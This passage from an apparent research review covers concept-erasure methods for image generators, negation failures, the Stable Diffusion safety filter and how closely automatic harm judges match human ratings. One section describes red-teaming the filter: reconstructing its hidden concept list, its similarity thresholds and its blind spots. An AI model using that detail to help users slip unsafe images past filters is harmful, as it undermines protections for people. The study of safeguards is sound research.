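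The prompt's own words were much less useful. In one example, a prompt about someone lying on a beach produced a nude picture. Of the words in the prompt, "on" had the attention most similar to that of "nude". Weakening "on" changed the whole figure, while weakening the noun for the person changed only the face. The nudity apparently came from the combination of words, so there was no single word to delete. *EIUP* therefore adds the attention for "nude" to the prompt's attention, then weakens the added attention.

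This helps explain why innocently worded I2P prompts so often lead to inappropriate images. It also suggests that a method can use the word "nudity" to target unrequested nudity if it looks for nudity in the picture rather than in the prompt.

### Damage to harmless pictures

Removing "nudity" also changes how a model draws people in general. Bui and colleagues generated 200 images for each of a range of words, before and after removal, and compared how well the images matched the words. The match worsened noticeably for "men", "women" and "person", but hardly at all for "bamboo" or "garbage truck". When they removed "garbage truck" instead, the match worsened for "boat", "car" and "bus".

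Many methods try to limit damage by keeping the model's response to a neutral text, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt, unchanged. In Bui and colleagues' test, removal barely affected neutral texts in the first place, so protecting them achieved little. Protecting "person" helped much more. Their own method searches for the word that the removal is currently damaging most and protects that:

$$\min_{\theta'} \max_{c_a}\; \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_n) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_a) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_a) \rVert^2$$

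Here $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta'$ is the edited model, $c_e$ is the target, $c_n$ is a neutral text and $c_a$ is the most affected word. On I2P prompts, NudeNet detected exposed body parts in 16.7% of the original model's images, 5.3% after Erased Stable Diffusion and 3.6% after this method. This method also tended to keep feet while removing breasts and genitals. Bui and colleagues attribute this to the protected words, since "person" is closer to "feet" than to "female breast".

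But removing "nudity" also strongly affects "naked". The formula provides no basis for removing "naked" while protecting "women", because both are strongly affected and neither is the target. A person has to make that distinction, for example by listing "naked" as a second target.

The damage to other concepts can be severe even for concrete objects. Bui and colleagues removed five of ten object classes at once, such as churches and golf balls, and used a classifier to check the other five. Unified Concept Editing removed all the targets, but the classifier recognised the remaining objects in only 23% of images, down from 78%. With the adversarial method, it recognised them in 55%. Sun and colleagues got a much better result for Unified Concept Editing, 98% for other objects, when they removed one object at a time.

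Upman and colleagues explain such damage by what a target's vector contains. Their starting point is AdaVD, a method that works during generation on the value vectors in cross-attention. It subtracts from each word's value vector $v$ the part that points in the direction of the target $t$:

$$v' = v - \frac{\langle t, v \rangle}{\langle t, t \rangle}\, t$$

A gate applies this only to words that resemble the target. The trouble is that the vector for "Snoopy" also contains features that he shares with Mickey Mouse, such as the look of a cartoon. Subtracting all of it takes some of those features from Mickey too. Upman and colleagues' method, CARE, replaces $t$ with a direction that avoids what the concepts to keep have in common with it:

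$$d = \left(\tfrac{1}{M} B^T B + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t$$

The rows of $B$ are the vectors of $M$ concepts that the developer wants to keep, and a smaller $\gamma$ protects them more strongly. The table shows the results for Snoopy. A lower CLIP score means better removal, and a lower FID means less damage. Upman and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from AdaVD's evaluation.

| Method | Snoopy (CLIP score) | Mickey (FID) | Dog (FID) | Legislator (FID) |
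|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 28.5 | – | – | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 27.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 | 49.1 |
| Negative prompt | 23.7 | 59.6 | 67.5 | 55.2 |
| MACE (edits the weights) | 20.8 | 118.0 | 43.3 | 66.0 |
| AdaVD | 20.3 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| CARE | 19.4 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 5.3 |

AdaVD and CARE removed Snoopy more thoroughly than the other methods and did far less damage, so thorough removal doesn't always mean more damage. CARE did involve a trade-off when it removed Snoopy and Mickey together, with a score of 22.6 for Mickey, against 19.9 with AdaVD.

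Upman and colleagues tested characters, art styles and celebrities, but not nudity, and AdaVD's precision doesn't seem to carry over to it. In a comparison on I2P with Stable Diffusion 1.5, *ActErase* (2026) reports that AdaVD reduced exposed bellies only from 152 to 115 and armpits from 124 to 119, while exposed buttocks rose from 12 to 25. Erased Stable Diffusion left 30 bellies, 32 armpits and 2 buttocks. Bellies and armpits are weak evidence of nudity, but the increase in buttocks suggests that AdaVD largely missed its target. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026), a study of video generators, describes nudity as deeply entangled with human structure. If so, the vector for "nudity" may contain little that the vectors for "person" and "body" don't share.

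Removing a concept can also spoil the harmless rest of a request. When Ren and colleagues asked for Iron Man watching fireworks by a lake, one method removed the fireworks along with Iron Man. To measure this effect, they wrote each prompt in two versions, one with the unwanted concept and one without it. They then generated images from the first version and used CLIP to compare them with the second. Every method scored worse on this test than on ordinary harmless prompts, even when they controlled for differences in wording between the two sets of prompts.

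Removing nudity may also remove the person. *EIUP* reports that Erased Stable Diffusion usually avoided a nude by drawing a forest. *SELECT* (2025) warns that replacing nudity with an unrelated concept makes a model lose the human figure, while replacing it with "people in clothes" neutralises nudity too weakly. Its chosen replacement includes "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves", which keeps a person in the picture.

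Removal can also damage harmless images that show some bare skin, so *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) checks that a model can still draw yoga and showering after its method is applied. *EMMA* found that removal frequently degraded visually related concepts and could amplify gender and ethnic bias. For instance, removing "nudity" could plausibly change pictures of women more than pictures of men, because CLIP links the word more strongly to female bodies. The safety measure would then disadvantage women more than men.

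### Could a longer description make exceptions?

The vector for "nudity" doesn't specify which nude pictures to keep. A longer description, such as "nudity except in classical paintings", would not fix this, because image models don't process exceptions as people do.

Text-to-image models handle even simple negation badly. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, an AAAI-26 paper by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, gives the example prompt "naked running is forbidden". A generator may respond with an explicit picture, because it can draw naked running but has no good way to draw a prohibition.

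That prompt is an illustration, and Zhao and colleagues measured less dramatic results. They tested four generators on 452 prompts, many with similarly ambiguous intentions. Without intervention, between 90.5% and 93.8% of the images were safe. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 91.0% and version 1.4 scored 90.5%, although version 3.5 has far larger text encoders in total. When a separate language model first rewrote the risky prompts, between 94.5% and 100% of the images were safe. Language models can evidently interpret the prohibition, but the rewriting happens outside the image generator.

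Larger tests of negation use ordinary scenes rather than harmful content. In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of images, one from a prompt that requests a concept and one from a prompt that negates it, such as "a desk without a lamp". Automatic judges scored how clearly the concept appeared in each image, from 0 to 1. The difference between the two scores would be 1 if a model always obeyed and 0 if the negation had no effect. The difference was at most 0.038 for three openly released models, including FLUX.2, and about 0.09 for GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image.

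These scores understate how well the models did, because the judges gave requested objects an average score of only about 0.64, so the difference could not reach 1. Most pairs were also too unclear to classify. Still, the models clearly drew the object in both images in 8 to 19% of pairs. They almost never drew it only in the image whose prompt ruled it out.

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing an exception, because the model has to draw an object and leave out one of its properties. For "a non-red cup", a picture without a cup counts as a failure. The study tested eleven model configurations with 4,800 prompts and checked its automatic scoring against human labels on 600 images. Nine of the eleven did worse with one negated statement than with one positive statement. For colours, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3%. A model that ignored "non-red" would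 presumably draw a red cup only occasionally, so the word "red" seems to have made the models draw red. On the most complex prompts, which combined two positive and two negated statements, no model got more than 8.4% of images right.

Better text encoders have not been enough so far. Elfatairy and colleagues replaced the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP built to handle negation, but accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The denoiser had learned to draw from the old encoder's vectors, so it may not have been able to use the new distinctions. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image score higher, so some progress seems possible, but their developers haven't shown which part of the system is responsible.

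All these tests concern users' prompts. The same misunderstanding would probably do more harm in a removal target, because the exception would become the main target. Given "nudity except in classical paintings", Erased Stable Diffusion would probably generate nude classical paintings as its training pictures and teach the model to avoid them. Safety guidance would also push pictures away from nude classical paintings.

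A developer could avoid negation by naming something narrower, such as "pornographic photograph", but erasing that would miss pornographic drawings and could easily damage "nude painting" too. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* found that erasing "red car" also harmed "red bus". The car and the bus share a colour, much as "pornographic photograph" and "nude painting" share nudity.

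A more promising option is to leave the exception out of the target text and put it on the list of concepts to keep. CARE's formula shows how this might work. Let "nudity" be the vector (1, 0), and suppose that "nude painting" is (0.8, 0.6), where the second number stands for the painted look. These positions are again invented. If the developer removes "nudity" with the strongest protection for "nude painting" ($\gamma$ close to zero), the direction to subtract is what remains of "nudity" after taking out everything it shares with the painting:

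$$d \propto (1, 0) - 0.8 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, -0.48)$$

The vector for "nude painting" has no component in this direction, so it doesn't change. With the gate fully open, the vector for "nudity" becomes (0.64, 0.48), which points in the same direction as "nude painting". Someone who asked for nudity without specifying a medium would therefore get a painting. This is roughly what the exception was meant to achieve, and it doesn't require the text encoder to handle the word "except" correctly.

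This calculation assumes that the model represents the painted look separately from nudity, which is doubtful given the entanglement described above. The exception would also apply to every nude painting, including pornographic ones. And it works only for distinctions that have a name and are represented in the vectors. "Painting" meets both conditions, but "with her consent" can't, because consent can't be judged from the image alone.

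### Wrong target or incomplete removal?

A perfect method for removing nudity would remove everything people would call nudity, however the prompt describes it, and change nothing else. It would clothe the person on the beach and leave the yoga class and Iron Man's fireworks unchanged. When real methods fail in these cases, the removal is incomplete or imprecise. Even the perfect method would remove Botticelli's Venus and the breast-examination guide and leave the sexualised picture of the secretary, so only these failures come from the specification.

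In most of the failures that researchers have measured, removal was incomplete or imprecise. Audits of edited models can often recover erased concepts. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited six erasure methods on 13 concepts and recovered everyday objects and nudity more often than most artistic styles and copyrighted content. The objects included bicycles and fire hydrants, which are no vaguer as targets than Snoopy.

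Shi and colleagues caution that their audit gave the edited models information about the target from the original model. The audit's success or failure at recovering a concept therefore doesn't prove whether the edited model had kept it intact or lost it. But the results for nudity show that a model can still respond internally to a concept it has stopped producing in ordinary use.

An audit of this kind doesn't test whether the developer chose the right target, and neither do the benchmarks that count exposed body parts. A model could pass all of them and still be unable to illustrate a medical leaflet. Testing the choice of target requires deciding which images a model should no longer produce, and until now automatic judges have mostly made that decision.

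## What did red-teaming reveal about Stable Diffusion's safety filter?

The safety filter that came with Stable Diffusion 1.4 checks images for harm using only a short list of words. The developers hid the list, but in 2022 Rando and colleagues reconstructed it and red-teamed the filter, meaning they deliberately attacked it to find its weaknesses.

### Seventeen similarity scores

The filter runs after the model has finished a picture. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a vector of 768 numbers. The filter calculates the cosine similarity between this vector and 17 stored ones, which CLIP's text encoder produced from words such as "nude". Each stored vector has its own threshold. If any of the similarities exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black image instead.

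Three further stored concepts all describe children. When a picture is close enough to one of them, the program makes the filter stricter by lowering the other 17 thresholds by 0.01. According to the code in Hugging Face's *safety checker*, the program withholds a picture if

$$\max_{i=1,\dots,17}\left[\cos(v, c_i) - \tau_i + a\right] > 0$$

where $v$ is the picture's vector, $c_i$ a stored concept and $\tau_i$ its threshold. The adjustment $a$ is 0.01 if the picture matches a child concept and 0 otherwise. (The pseudocode in the paper swaps these two values, but the paper's own explanation agrees with the code.)

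Take a picture of a crowded swimming pool. The thresholds in this table are real, but the similarities are invented.

| Concept | Threshold | Similarity (invented) | Score with $a = 0$ | Score with $a = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sexual" | 0.18 | 0.165 | −0.015 | −0.005 |
| "nude" | 0.19 | 0.184 | −0.006 | +0.004 |
| "explicit content" | 0.19 | 0.160 | −0.030 | −0.020 |

If the other 14 scores are also negative, the user sees the picture. If the picture also matches a child concept, its score for "nude" rises above zero and the program withholds it. The adjustment therefore affects only pictures already within 0.01 of a threshold.

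### What the list leaves out

The developers published the 17 vectors without the words behind them. To recover them, Rando and colleagues ran CLIP's text encoder over lists of common words, body parts and obscenities, and looked for outputs that matched the stored vectors. They recovered 15 concepts exactly and found close matches for the other two. After releasing the paper, they learned of a plain-text list of the concepts in a repository owned by LAION, which compiled Stable Diffusion's training images. The list confirmed their results.

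All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex. Some are body parts, some are general words such as "naked" and "porn", and others are content labels such as "nsfw" (not safe for work), "18+" and "uncensored".

The filter's list of concepts doesn't cover violence. When Rando and colleagues generated pictures of killing and starvation, the filter let them through, including violent pictures of children. The child concepts don't help because they only make the filter stricter about sexual content. The filter also allowed realistic pictures of real people in absurd situations, which OpenAI prohibited for DALL-E at the time.

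Because of these omissions, the filter misses much of what people object to. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a paper on the competition that supplied the images for the Google rating study, reports that the filter flagged only 40% of the images that people had marked as unsafe. The filter isn't reliable for sexual content either, since Rando and colleagues found that users could evade it without knowing what was on the list.

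### Donald Trump in a swimsuit

The filter also blocks harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of 15. When they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. With only 15 pictures, the true rate for Trump could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to four-fifths. Bare skin alone can't explain the blocking, because the other swimmers presumably showed about as much.

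The blocked examples in the paper all exceeded the threshold for "nsfw", and some also exceeded the thresholds for "uncensored" and "18+". These words are warnings about content and don't describe anything visible in a picture. Perhaps CLIP's training data often contained pictures of Trump near such warnings, but Rando and colleagues didn't trace the cause.

Other false positives are even harder to explain. Two abstract images matched both a child concept and "nude". In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis (2022) describes how the filter blocked a picture of dolphins she wanted for a blog post. The code records which concepts a picture matches but returns only a yes or no, so she couldn't tell what had triggered the filter. Schramowski and colleagues decided against using the filter to assess images in their own tests because of its high false-positive rate.

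Beyond these individual cases, *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) found that women accounted for 35% of the original images in its test but 52% of the filter's "unsafe" labels. These figures don't measure how many of the flagged images were harmless, so the filter may be stricter with women, or Stable Diffusion may draw them with fewer clothes.

### Why similarity to a word is a poor test of harm

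CLIP summarises the whole picture in one vector, so a small detail may have little influence on the score. But people can find an otherwise ordinary picture unacceptable because of a single explicit detail. Rando and colleagues suggest checking each part of a picture separately, or training CLIP to give explicit content more weight.

CLIP's associations can also disadvantage some groups of people. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* repeats a warning from CLIP's developers, who had the model sort photographs of people into categories that included crimes and animals. They found significant disparities by race and gender, which changed when they altered the set of categories. A filter built on CLIP can therefore treat groups of people differently depending on which words its developers choose.

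The thresholds are also low. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports that the makers of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images, used CLIP to discard every image-caption pair with a similarity below 0.3. The filter's thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22, so it can block a picture whose similarity to "nude" is too low for LAION-400M to have kept the two as a pair. The comparison is rough, because typical similarities differ between versions of CLIP and between single words and full captions. But low thresholds would help to explain why dolphins and abstract images set off the filter.

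Raising the thresholds would block fewer explicit pictures. Adding concepts such as "gore" would presumably catch some violent pictures, but each new concept creates another chance of a false alarm, because one match is enough to block a picture.

Like safety guidance, the rule cannot make exceptions, because stored concepts can only count against a picture. If a generated picture of Venus exceeds the threshold for "nude", the filter blocks it, however close it is to "Renaissance painting".

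### Should the developers have published the list?

Rando and colleagues argue that developers should document their safety measures openly. They cite the computer security principle that a system's protection shouldn't depend on keeping its components secret. Someone who built a children's application on Stable Diffusion might have assumed that the filter blocked gore. If the list of blocked concepts had been public, they would have known to add another check. Rando and colleagues also worry that developers could use hidden lists for censorship. They recommend that developers publish their filters' known failures and name a contact for reporting new ones.

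The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. But *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a change by natolambert that the maintainers accepted into Stable Diffusion's documentation, says the aim was to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

Neither reason is convincing. Rando and colleagues accept that exposure is a valid concern but think the drawbacks of secrecy outweigh it. The developers could have put the list behind a content warning, or said that the filter checked only for sexual content without showing anyone the list. Secrecy also did little to prevent reverse-engineering, because the search through the word lists took about a minute on a graphics card that anyone could rent for less than a dollar. It mostly kept the information from people who wouldn't go to that trouble. One user, replying to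 natolambert, asked for at least broad hints about what the filter detected besides nudity, when in fact it detected nothing else.

In June 2026, the filter's model card still had the placeholder "More information needed" under training data, metrics and results. *No Safe Dose* (2026) applied the filter and three newer judges to 7.94 million training images. The filter flagged 2.43% of them, while LlavaGuard flagged 1.21%, ShieldGemma 1.72% and LlamaGuard-3 12.76%. These rates don't establish which judge is right, and they are difficult to interpret without knowing what each judge counts as unsafe.

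### Is this a failure of the model's ethical judgement?

Rando and colleagues' paper is weak evidence that models' ethical judgement falls short of human standards, though Kim and colleagues cite it for that claim. The filter ignores violence because people left it off the list of blocked concepts, and they could have added "gore" without changing CLIP.

The false positives are more relevant because they show a real difference between a model's associations and human judgement. People chose the word "nsfw", but CLIP linked it to pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, which hardly anyone would consider explicit. However, Rando and colleagues came across only a few such examples, without a systematic search, and they collected no human ratings to compare with the filter's decisions.

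The filter is also separate from the generator. Stable Diffusion's generator uses CLIP's text encoder, so it may share some of the filter's accidental associations, but Rando and colleagues didn't test this. They studied one short list of concepts and one similarity rule, so their results can't establish what the generator treats as harmful, let alone what models in general do.

The paper is better evidence for Kim and colleagues' other claim, that words specify harm poorly. Even 17 words and phrases about a single subject produced false alarms and allowed no exceptions. But the fact that the list omitted violence suggests it was too short, which more words could partly fix.

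### What open models ship with now

Rando and colleagues expected careful selection of training data to prevent unsafe uses much better than any output filter. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) offers some support, as it compares three generations of Stable Diffusion and finds that people used the 2.x versions, whose developers had filtered the training data, much less for sexual content. This is only a correlation, and users may have had other reasons to avoid those versions. The paper also warns that filtering is not always enough and that much of the misuse involves modified copies of open models.

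Open models now differ widely in the protection they come with. Black Forest Labs took safety measures before releasing FLUX.2 dev, and supplies it with filters that check prompts and finished pictures for sexual content and infringements of intellectual property. The licence requires anyone who runs the model to use filters or manual review, and the company says it may check known deployers at random. It also provides a gore filter that developers can adjust to their needs. This fills the most obvious gap in the 2022 filter, though the model card doesn't define gore or give the filters' error rates.

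Qwen-Image, which Alibaba's AI team Qwen (2025) released under a permissive licence, has no safety filter. Its model card doesn't mention one, and the sample code saves the picture without checking it. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists five components, none of them a safety checker. NVIDIA, which also distributes Qwen-Image, makes users responsible for adding guardrails before they deploy it.

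Microsoft's Mage-Flow, an image model from July 2026, reportedly had a filter that explained its rejections in words. In *Content filter is utterly broken*, a user complains that it rejected a description of a woman in a low-cut dress because of her cleavage and "provocative posing". The user also reports that the model drew a nude the prompt hadn't asked for. This is one person's unverified account, and M-vdBerg writes in *Mage-Flow* that the model has since disappeared from Hugging Face. If the account is accurate, the user was given a reason and could dispute it, while Boykis never learned why her dolphins were rejected.

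## How closely do automatic judges match human judgements of harm?

Nearly every removal rate quoted so far comes from an automatic judge, usually NudeNet, Q16 or a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images as well as text). These judges measure different things, only some of which relate to what people find harmful.

### What each judge looks for

NudeNet contains two programs, a detector and a classifier. The detector labels each body part it finds, for example as "female breast exposed", and gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1. The researcher decides which labels count as nudity and how high the score must be. Lee and colleagues count an image as nude if any label on their list scores above 0.45.

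These lists differ so much that "nudity rate" has no fixed meaning.

| Study | Exposed parts that count | Woman with bare breasts | Shirtless man | Barefoot woman in a dress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schramowski and colleagues | Genitals | No | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues, on I2P | Genitals and breasts of either sex | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gong and colleagues, headline totals | These and others, including bellies, armpits and feet | Yes | Yes | Yes |

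The women in the Renaissance painting, the explicit illustration, the medical photograph and the fake nude have equally bare breasts. None of the four pictures counts as nude under Schramowski and colleagues' list, but all four do under Lee and colleagues' list, provided that the detector recognises a painted breast as easily as a photographed one. No choice of labels can separate the four, because the labels carry no information about pose, medium, purpose or consent.

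NudeNet's classifier assigns a whole picture a single probability of being unsafe. Its training examples of "unsafe" were pornographic images, so a pose or a close-up of a torso may raise the probability even if the person is clothed. This could help it catch sexualised pictures that the detector misses. But its output doesn't show what in the picture raised the probability, and it wasn't trained to recognise violence.

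Q16 covers a wider range of content. Its name refers to a question in a standard questionnaire about datasets, which asks whether the data might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety. Q16 uses CLIP, but its developers didn't write down words for "offensive" and "inoffensive". They learned a vector for each from photographs that people had rated for moral content, much as one learns a soft token. The program compares a picture's vector $v$ with both and picks the closer one:

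$$\text{label} = \arg\max_{k} \cos(v, p_k), \qquad k \in \{\text{offensive}, \text{inoffensive}\}$$

Human ratings shaped Q16 from the start, though people rated photographs, not generated nudes. Its weakness is that it gives everything offensive the same label. Kim and colleagues used it to test the removal of "bleeding" on I2P's shocking prompts. Unified Concept Editing lowered the share of offensive images only from 65.8% to 61.8%, but these figures don't measure how much blood it removed, since a picture can be shocking without any.

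A vision-language model can judge an image against an operator's written policy on what is forbidden, and it often explains its verdict. LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma are specialised for this, while a general model such as InternVL2.5 can do it with suitable instructions. Unlike the other judges, a vision-language model could in principle follow a policy that makes exceptions for art or medicine, but it can't tell from the picture whether someone consented.

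An automatic judge may also assess more than it was asked to. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT 4o to assess only how well different methods had removed an artist's style, but its answers also took account of image quality, artefacts and how well the pictures depicted the requested objects. Some of the human raters in Google's study did the same when they objected to malformed faces.

### Two verdicts from the same tool

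Kim and colleagues reported two rates for "<country> body" pictures, each from a different NudeNet program. Before any editing, the classifier labelled 74.18% of the pictures unsafe, while the detector found exposed body parts in 32.14%. The classifier therefore labelled at least 42% of the pictures unsafe even though the detector found no exposed body parts in them.

Those pictures may have shown people in underwear and suggestive poses, which many viewers might object to. Or the classifier may treat any close view of a body as pornography because so many bodies appeared in its pornographic examples. If so, this prompt is a difficult test for it, because the prompt asks for a body.

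The choice between the classifier and the detector can reverse a comparison of removal methods. When the target was "nudity", the classifier called 51.5% of Forget-Me-Not's pictures unsafe and 58.1% of Safe Latent Diffusion's, so Forget-Me-Not looks slightly better. But the detector found exposed body parts in 27.8% of Forget-Me-Not's pictures, almost three times the 9.8% it found for Safe Latent Diffusion. Kim and colleagues also compared the word "nudity" with their learned token in nine settings, and in five of them the token lowered the classifier's rate but raised the detector's.

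On I2P, Schramowski and colleagues flagged 39% of images using Q16 and NudeNet together, while Lee and colleagues flagged 17.8% using NudeNet alone. Much of this difference arises because a nudity detector ignores violence and hate. The 39% is close to the 41% that Chen and colleagues' experts considered unsafe.

Agreement between an automatic judge and humans has to be measured image by image, because opposite errors cancel out in the totals. If a judge wrongly flags 20 images out of 100 and misses another 20 that are harmful, its total is exactly right but 40 of its verdicts are wrong.

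### A test on images that people submitted as harmful

*Adversarial Nibbler* compares two automatic judges with human raters on about 1,500 images from the competition. An image counted as safe if at least three of its five trained raters said so. One automatic judge combined seven proprietary classifiers and flagged an image if any of them gave a probability of harm above 50%. The other was Stable Diffusion's filter.

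| | Seven classifiers | Stable Diffusion's filter |
|---|---|---|
| People and judge: unsafe | 60.6% | 28.2% |
| Only people: unsafe | 9.9% | 42.3% |
| Only judge: unsafe | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| People and judge: safe | 25.7% | 28.2% |
| Same verdict | 86.3% | 56.4% |

The raters considered about 70% of the images unsafe. A judge that flagged every image would therefore have agreed with them about 70% of the time, more often than the filter did. The seven classifiers did much better than that, and caught 86% of the images the raters considered unsafe.

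The classifiers' success varied greatly with the type of harm. They caught 99.5% of the unsafe images in the sexual category, but only 58.8% in the violent category and 23.5%, or about 4 of 17, in the category of stereotypes and bias. They caught just under half of the images that raters thought targeted a nationality.

The 99.5% figure may overstate how closely classifiers and people agree about nudity. The raters' form defined sexually explicit imagery as depicting a person "portraying nudity or engaged in sexual conduct", so any nude qualified. A majority of raters considered only about ten of the 805 images in this category safe, and the classifiers flagged about eight of those ten. This is a tiny sample, but it's the part of the test that shows whether the classifiers can let an acceptable picture pass.

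Many of the pictures may have looked like art, since the prompt words most strongly associated with sexual images included "art", "illustration" and the names of the painters Alphonse Mucha and Boris Vallejo. The raters still rejected nearly all the images in the category. Perhaps the pictures were explicit whatever their style, or the definition left the raters little room for exceptions. One participant submitted more than a third of the images, so that person's favourite prompts may have had a large influence.

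These results don't show how often the judges would wrongly flag harmless images in ordinary use, because competitors had selected every image as harmful. The judges' accuracy on holiday photographs or museum collections would have to be tested separately.

### Vision-language judges and a varied group of raters

Rastogi and colleagues tested LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma on the 1,000 images that their 637 ordinary raters judged. LlavaGuard classified 34% as unsafe and ShieldGemma 25%. By majority vote, the five trained raters judged 24% unsafe.

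ShieldGemma and the trained raters flagged almost the same number of images, but often different ones. The table shows how often both models and the trained raters reached the same verdict. The last column can be calculated from the other figures.

| Type of image | Number | All three: safe | All three: unsafe | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 300 | 115 | 51 | 134 |
| Violent | 250 | 87 | 21 | 142 |
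| Biased | 450 | 307 | 16 | 127 |
| Total | 1,000 | 509 | 88 | 403 |

The judges were unanimous on 597 images. If their verdicts had been unrelated, with the same overall rates, they would have been unanimous on about 400. So the models detect something that trained people also respond to, but replacing one judge with another would change a large share of the verdicts, at least on images chosen to be divisive.

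ShieldGemma flagged more of the training images in *No Safe Dose* than LlavaGuard did, so LlavaGuard is not consistently the stricter model. Which of the two is stricter seems to depend on the kind of picture, though differences in settings may also have played a part.

The high agreement on biased images comes mostly from pictures that all three labelled safe. But both models, like the trained raters, missed a large share of the biased images that the ordinary raters considered harmful. LlavaGuard missed fewer of the explicit and violent images, while ShieldGemma did better only on the explicit ones. Some of these errors may come from the policies, since a judge whose policy doesn't mention stereotypes would miss them for the same reason that Stable Diffusion's filter misses violence.

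Rastogi and colleagues used the ordinary raters' most common score as the human verdict on an image, but on average only about 15 of some 32 raters gave that score. A judge can therefore be counted as wrong even when many individual raters would have agreed with it.

### Can a model judge on behalf of a group?

Rastogi and colleagues also tried to make a judge adopt different people's views. They gave a small general model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma, each image with its prompt and asked for a harm score from 0 to 4. In one version of the instructions, they told the model to take the perspective of a particular group, such as Asian women of a certain age. They then compared its scores with those of human raters from each of their 30 groups.

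Their measure was Kendall's tau, which checks whether two judges put pairs of images in the same order. Without ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order and $D$ the number in opposite orders. (Rastogi and colleagues used a variant that allows for ties.) A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. The average was 0.024 without a group and 0.23 with one. If there were no ties, the model would have ordered about 51% of pairs correctly in the first case and 62% in the second.

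The apparent tenfold improvement may not come entirely from telling the model whose view to take, because only the published instructions that name a group explain that 0 means safe and 4 very unsafe. Without that explanation, the model may have used the numbers inconsistently or even backwards. The explanation alone might account for most of the gain. Adding sample ratings made no clear difference, although the samples in the published instructions pair a score with a prompt and include no picture.

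Even 0.23 is a low correlation, but it doesn't prove the model judged badly. Each of the 30 groups supplied only about one rating per image, and one person's rating is a noisy measure of what a group thinks. A model that predicted the group's average view very well could therefore still correlate only modestly with these ratings. Rastogi and colleagues also note that larger models might do better.

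### What the AUROC of 0.882 compares

Kim and colleagues report that their reward model for nudity "generally aligns" with NudeNet, with an AUROC of 0.882. A reward model is a model that researchers train on human ratings to predict how people would score a new image. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two classes:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

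Here $s^+$ is the score of a randomly chosen image from the positive class, and $s^-$ is the score of one from the negative class. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. If NudeNet supplied the classes, the figure means the reward model scored an unsafe image higher than a safe one about 88% of the time.

The figure of 0.882 measures NudeNet's agreement with a reward model, not with people. The reward model is a small network that takes CLIP's vector for an image and predicts the answers of five people, who gave 650 responses on 450 images. When it differs from NudeNet, the cause may be that NudeNet differs from those five people, or that the reward model predicted their answers badly. NudeNet's agreement with the people themselves could therefore be higher or lower than 0.882.

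The pictures also came from prompts such as "a photo of a naked body" and "a rendering of a sexy woman". None of the ten keywords refers to a museum, a breastfeeding mother or a medical guide. A judge could do well on such images by recognising bare skin and sexual poses, and still fail on Kim and colleagues' example of the masterpiece and the illustration.

An AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold for flagging an image. Suppose two judges rank a thousand images identically, but one flags the top 320 and the other the top 740. The first judge's scores would perfectly separate the images the second flags from those it doesn't, giving an AUROC of 1, although the two disagree about 420 images. The AUROC of 0.882 therefore can't show which of NudeNet's two rates for the "<country> body" pictures is closer to human opinion.

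Kim and colleagues think the remaining difference shows the limits of relying only on models. That may be true, but to show it they would need to compare NudeNet's output directly with people's answers. Even then, five people are too few to represent a human standard. Based on the agreement statistic Kim and colleagues report, two of the five would have given the same answer about 84% of the time if they had to choose between two answers.

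### A nude statue with the worst possible score

Because NudeNet has biases and raises false alarms, Lee and colleagues added a vision-language model, InternVL2.5 with 8 billion parameters. They gave it a content policy and asked it for a safety score from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (no prohibited content).

In one sample response, InternVL described a picture from the unedited Stable Diffusion as a white statue of a nude woman with visible breasts and buttocks, one hand on her head and the other on her hip. It found no violence, hate or involvement of minors, and gave the picture a 1.

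The policy made this verdict almost inevitable. It prohibits nudity, lists visible buttocks and breasts as examples, and makes no exception for art. The scoring guide gives explicit nudity as an example of a 1, alongside child abuse material and graphic violence. Few people would put a statue in the same class as footage of a mutilation. But InternVL recognised the statue correctly and followed its instructions, so if the verdict is wrong, the mistake is in the policy.

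Such a policy isn't unusual, since Meta's makes no exception for generated art either.

The sample can't show whether InternVL can make a more nuanced judgement. To find out, one could give it the same picture with a policy that permits nude statues and paintings. If the score rose to 5, the model would have passed a simple version of Kim and colleagues' test. If it stayed at 1, the judge would be at fault. A full test would need many pictures, including pornographic paintings and sexualised photographs of statues, to check that the judge doesn't approve every painting or statue regardless of what it depicts or how it is photographed.

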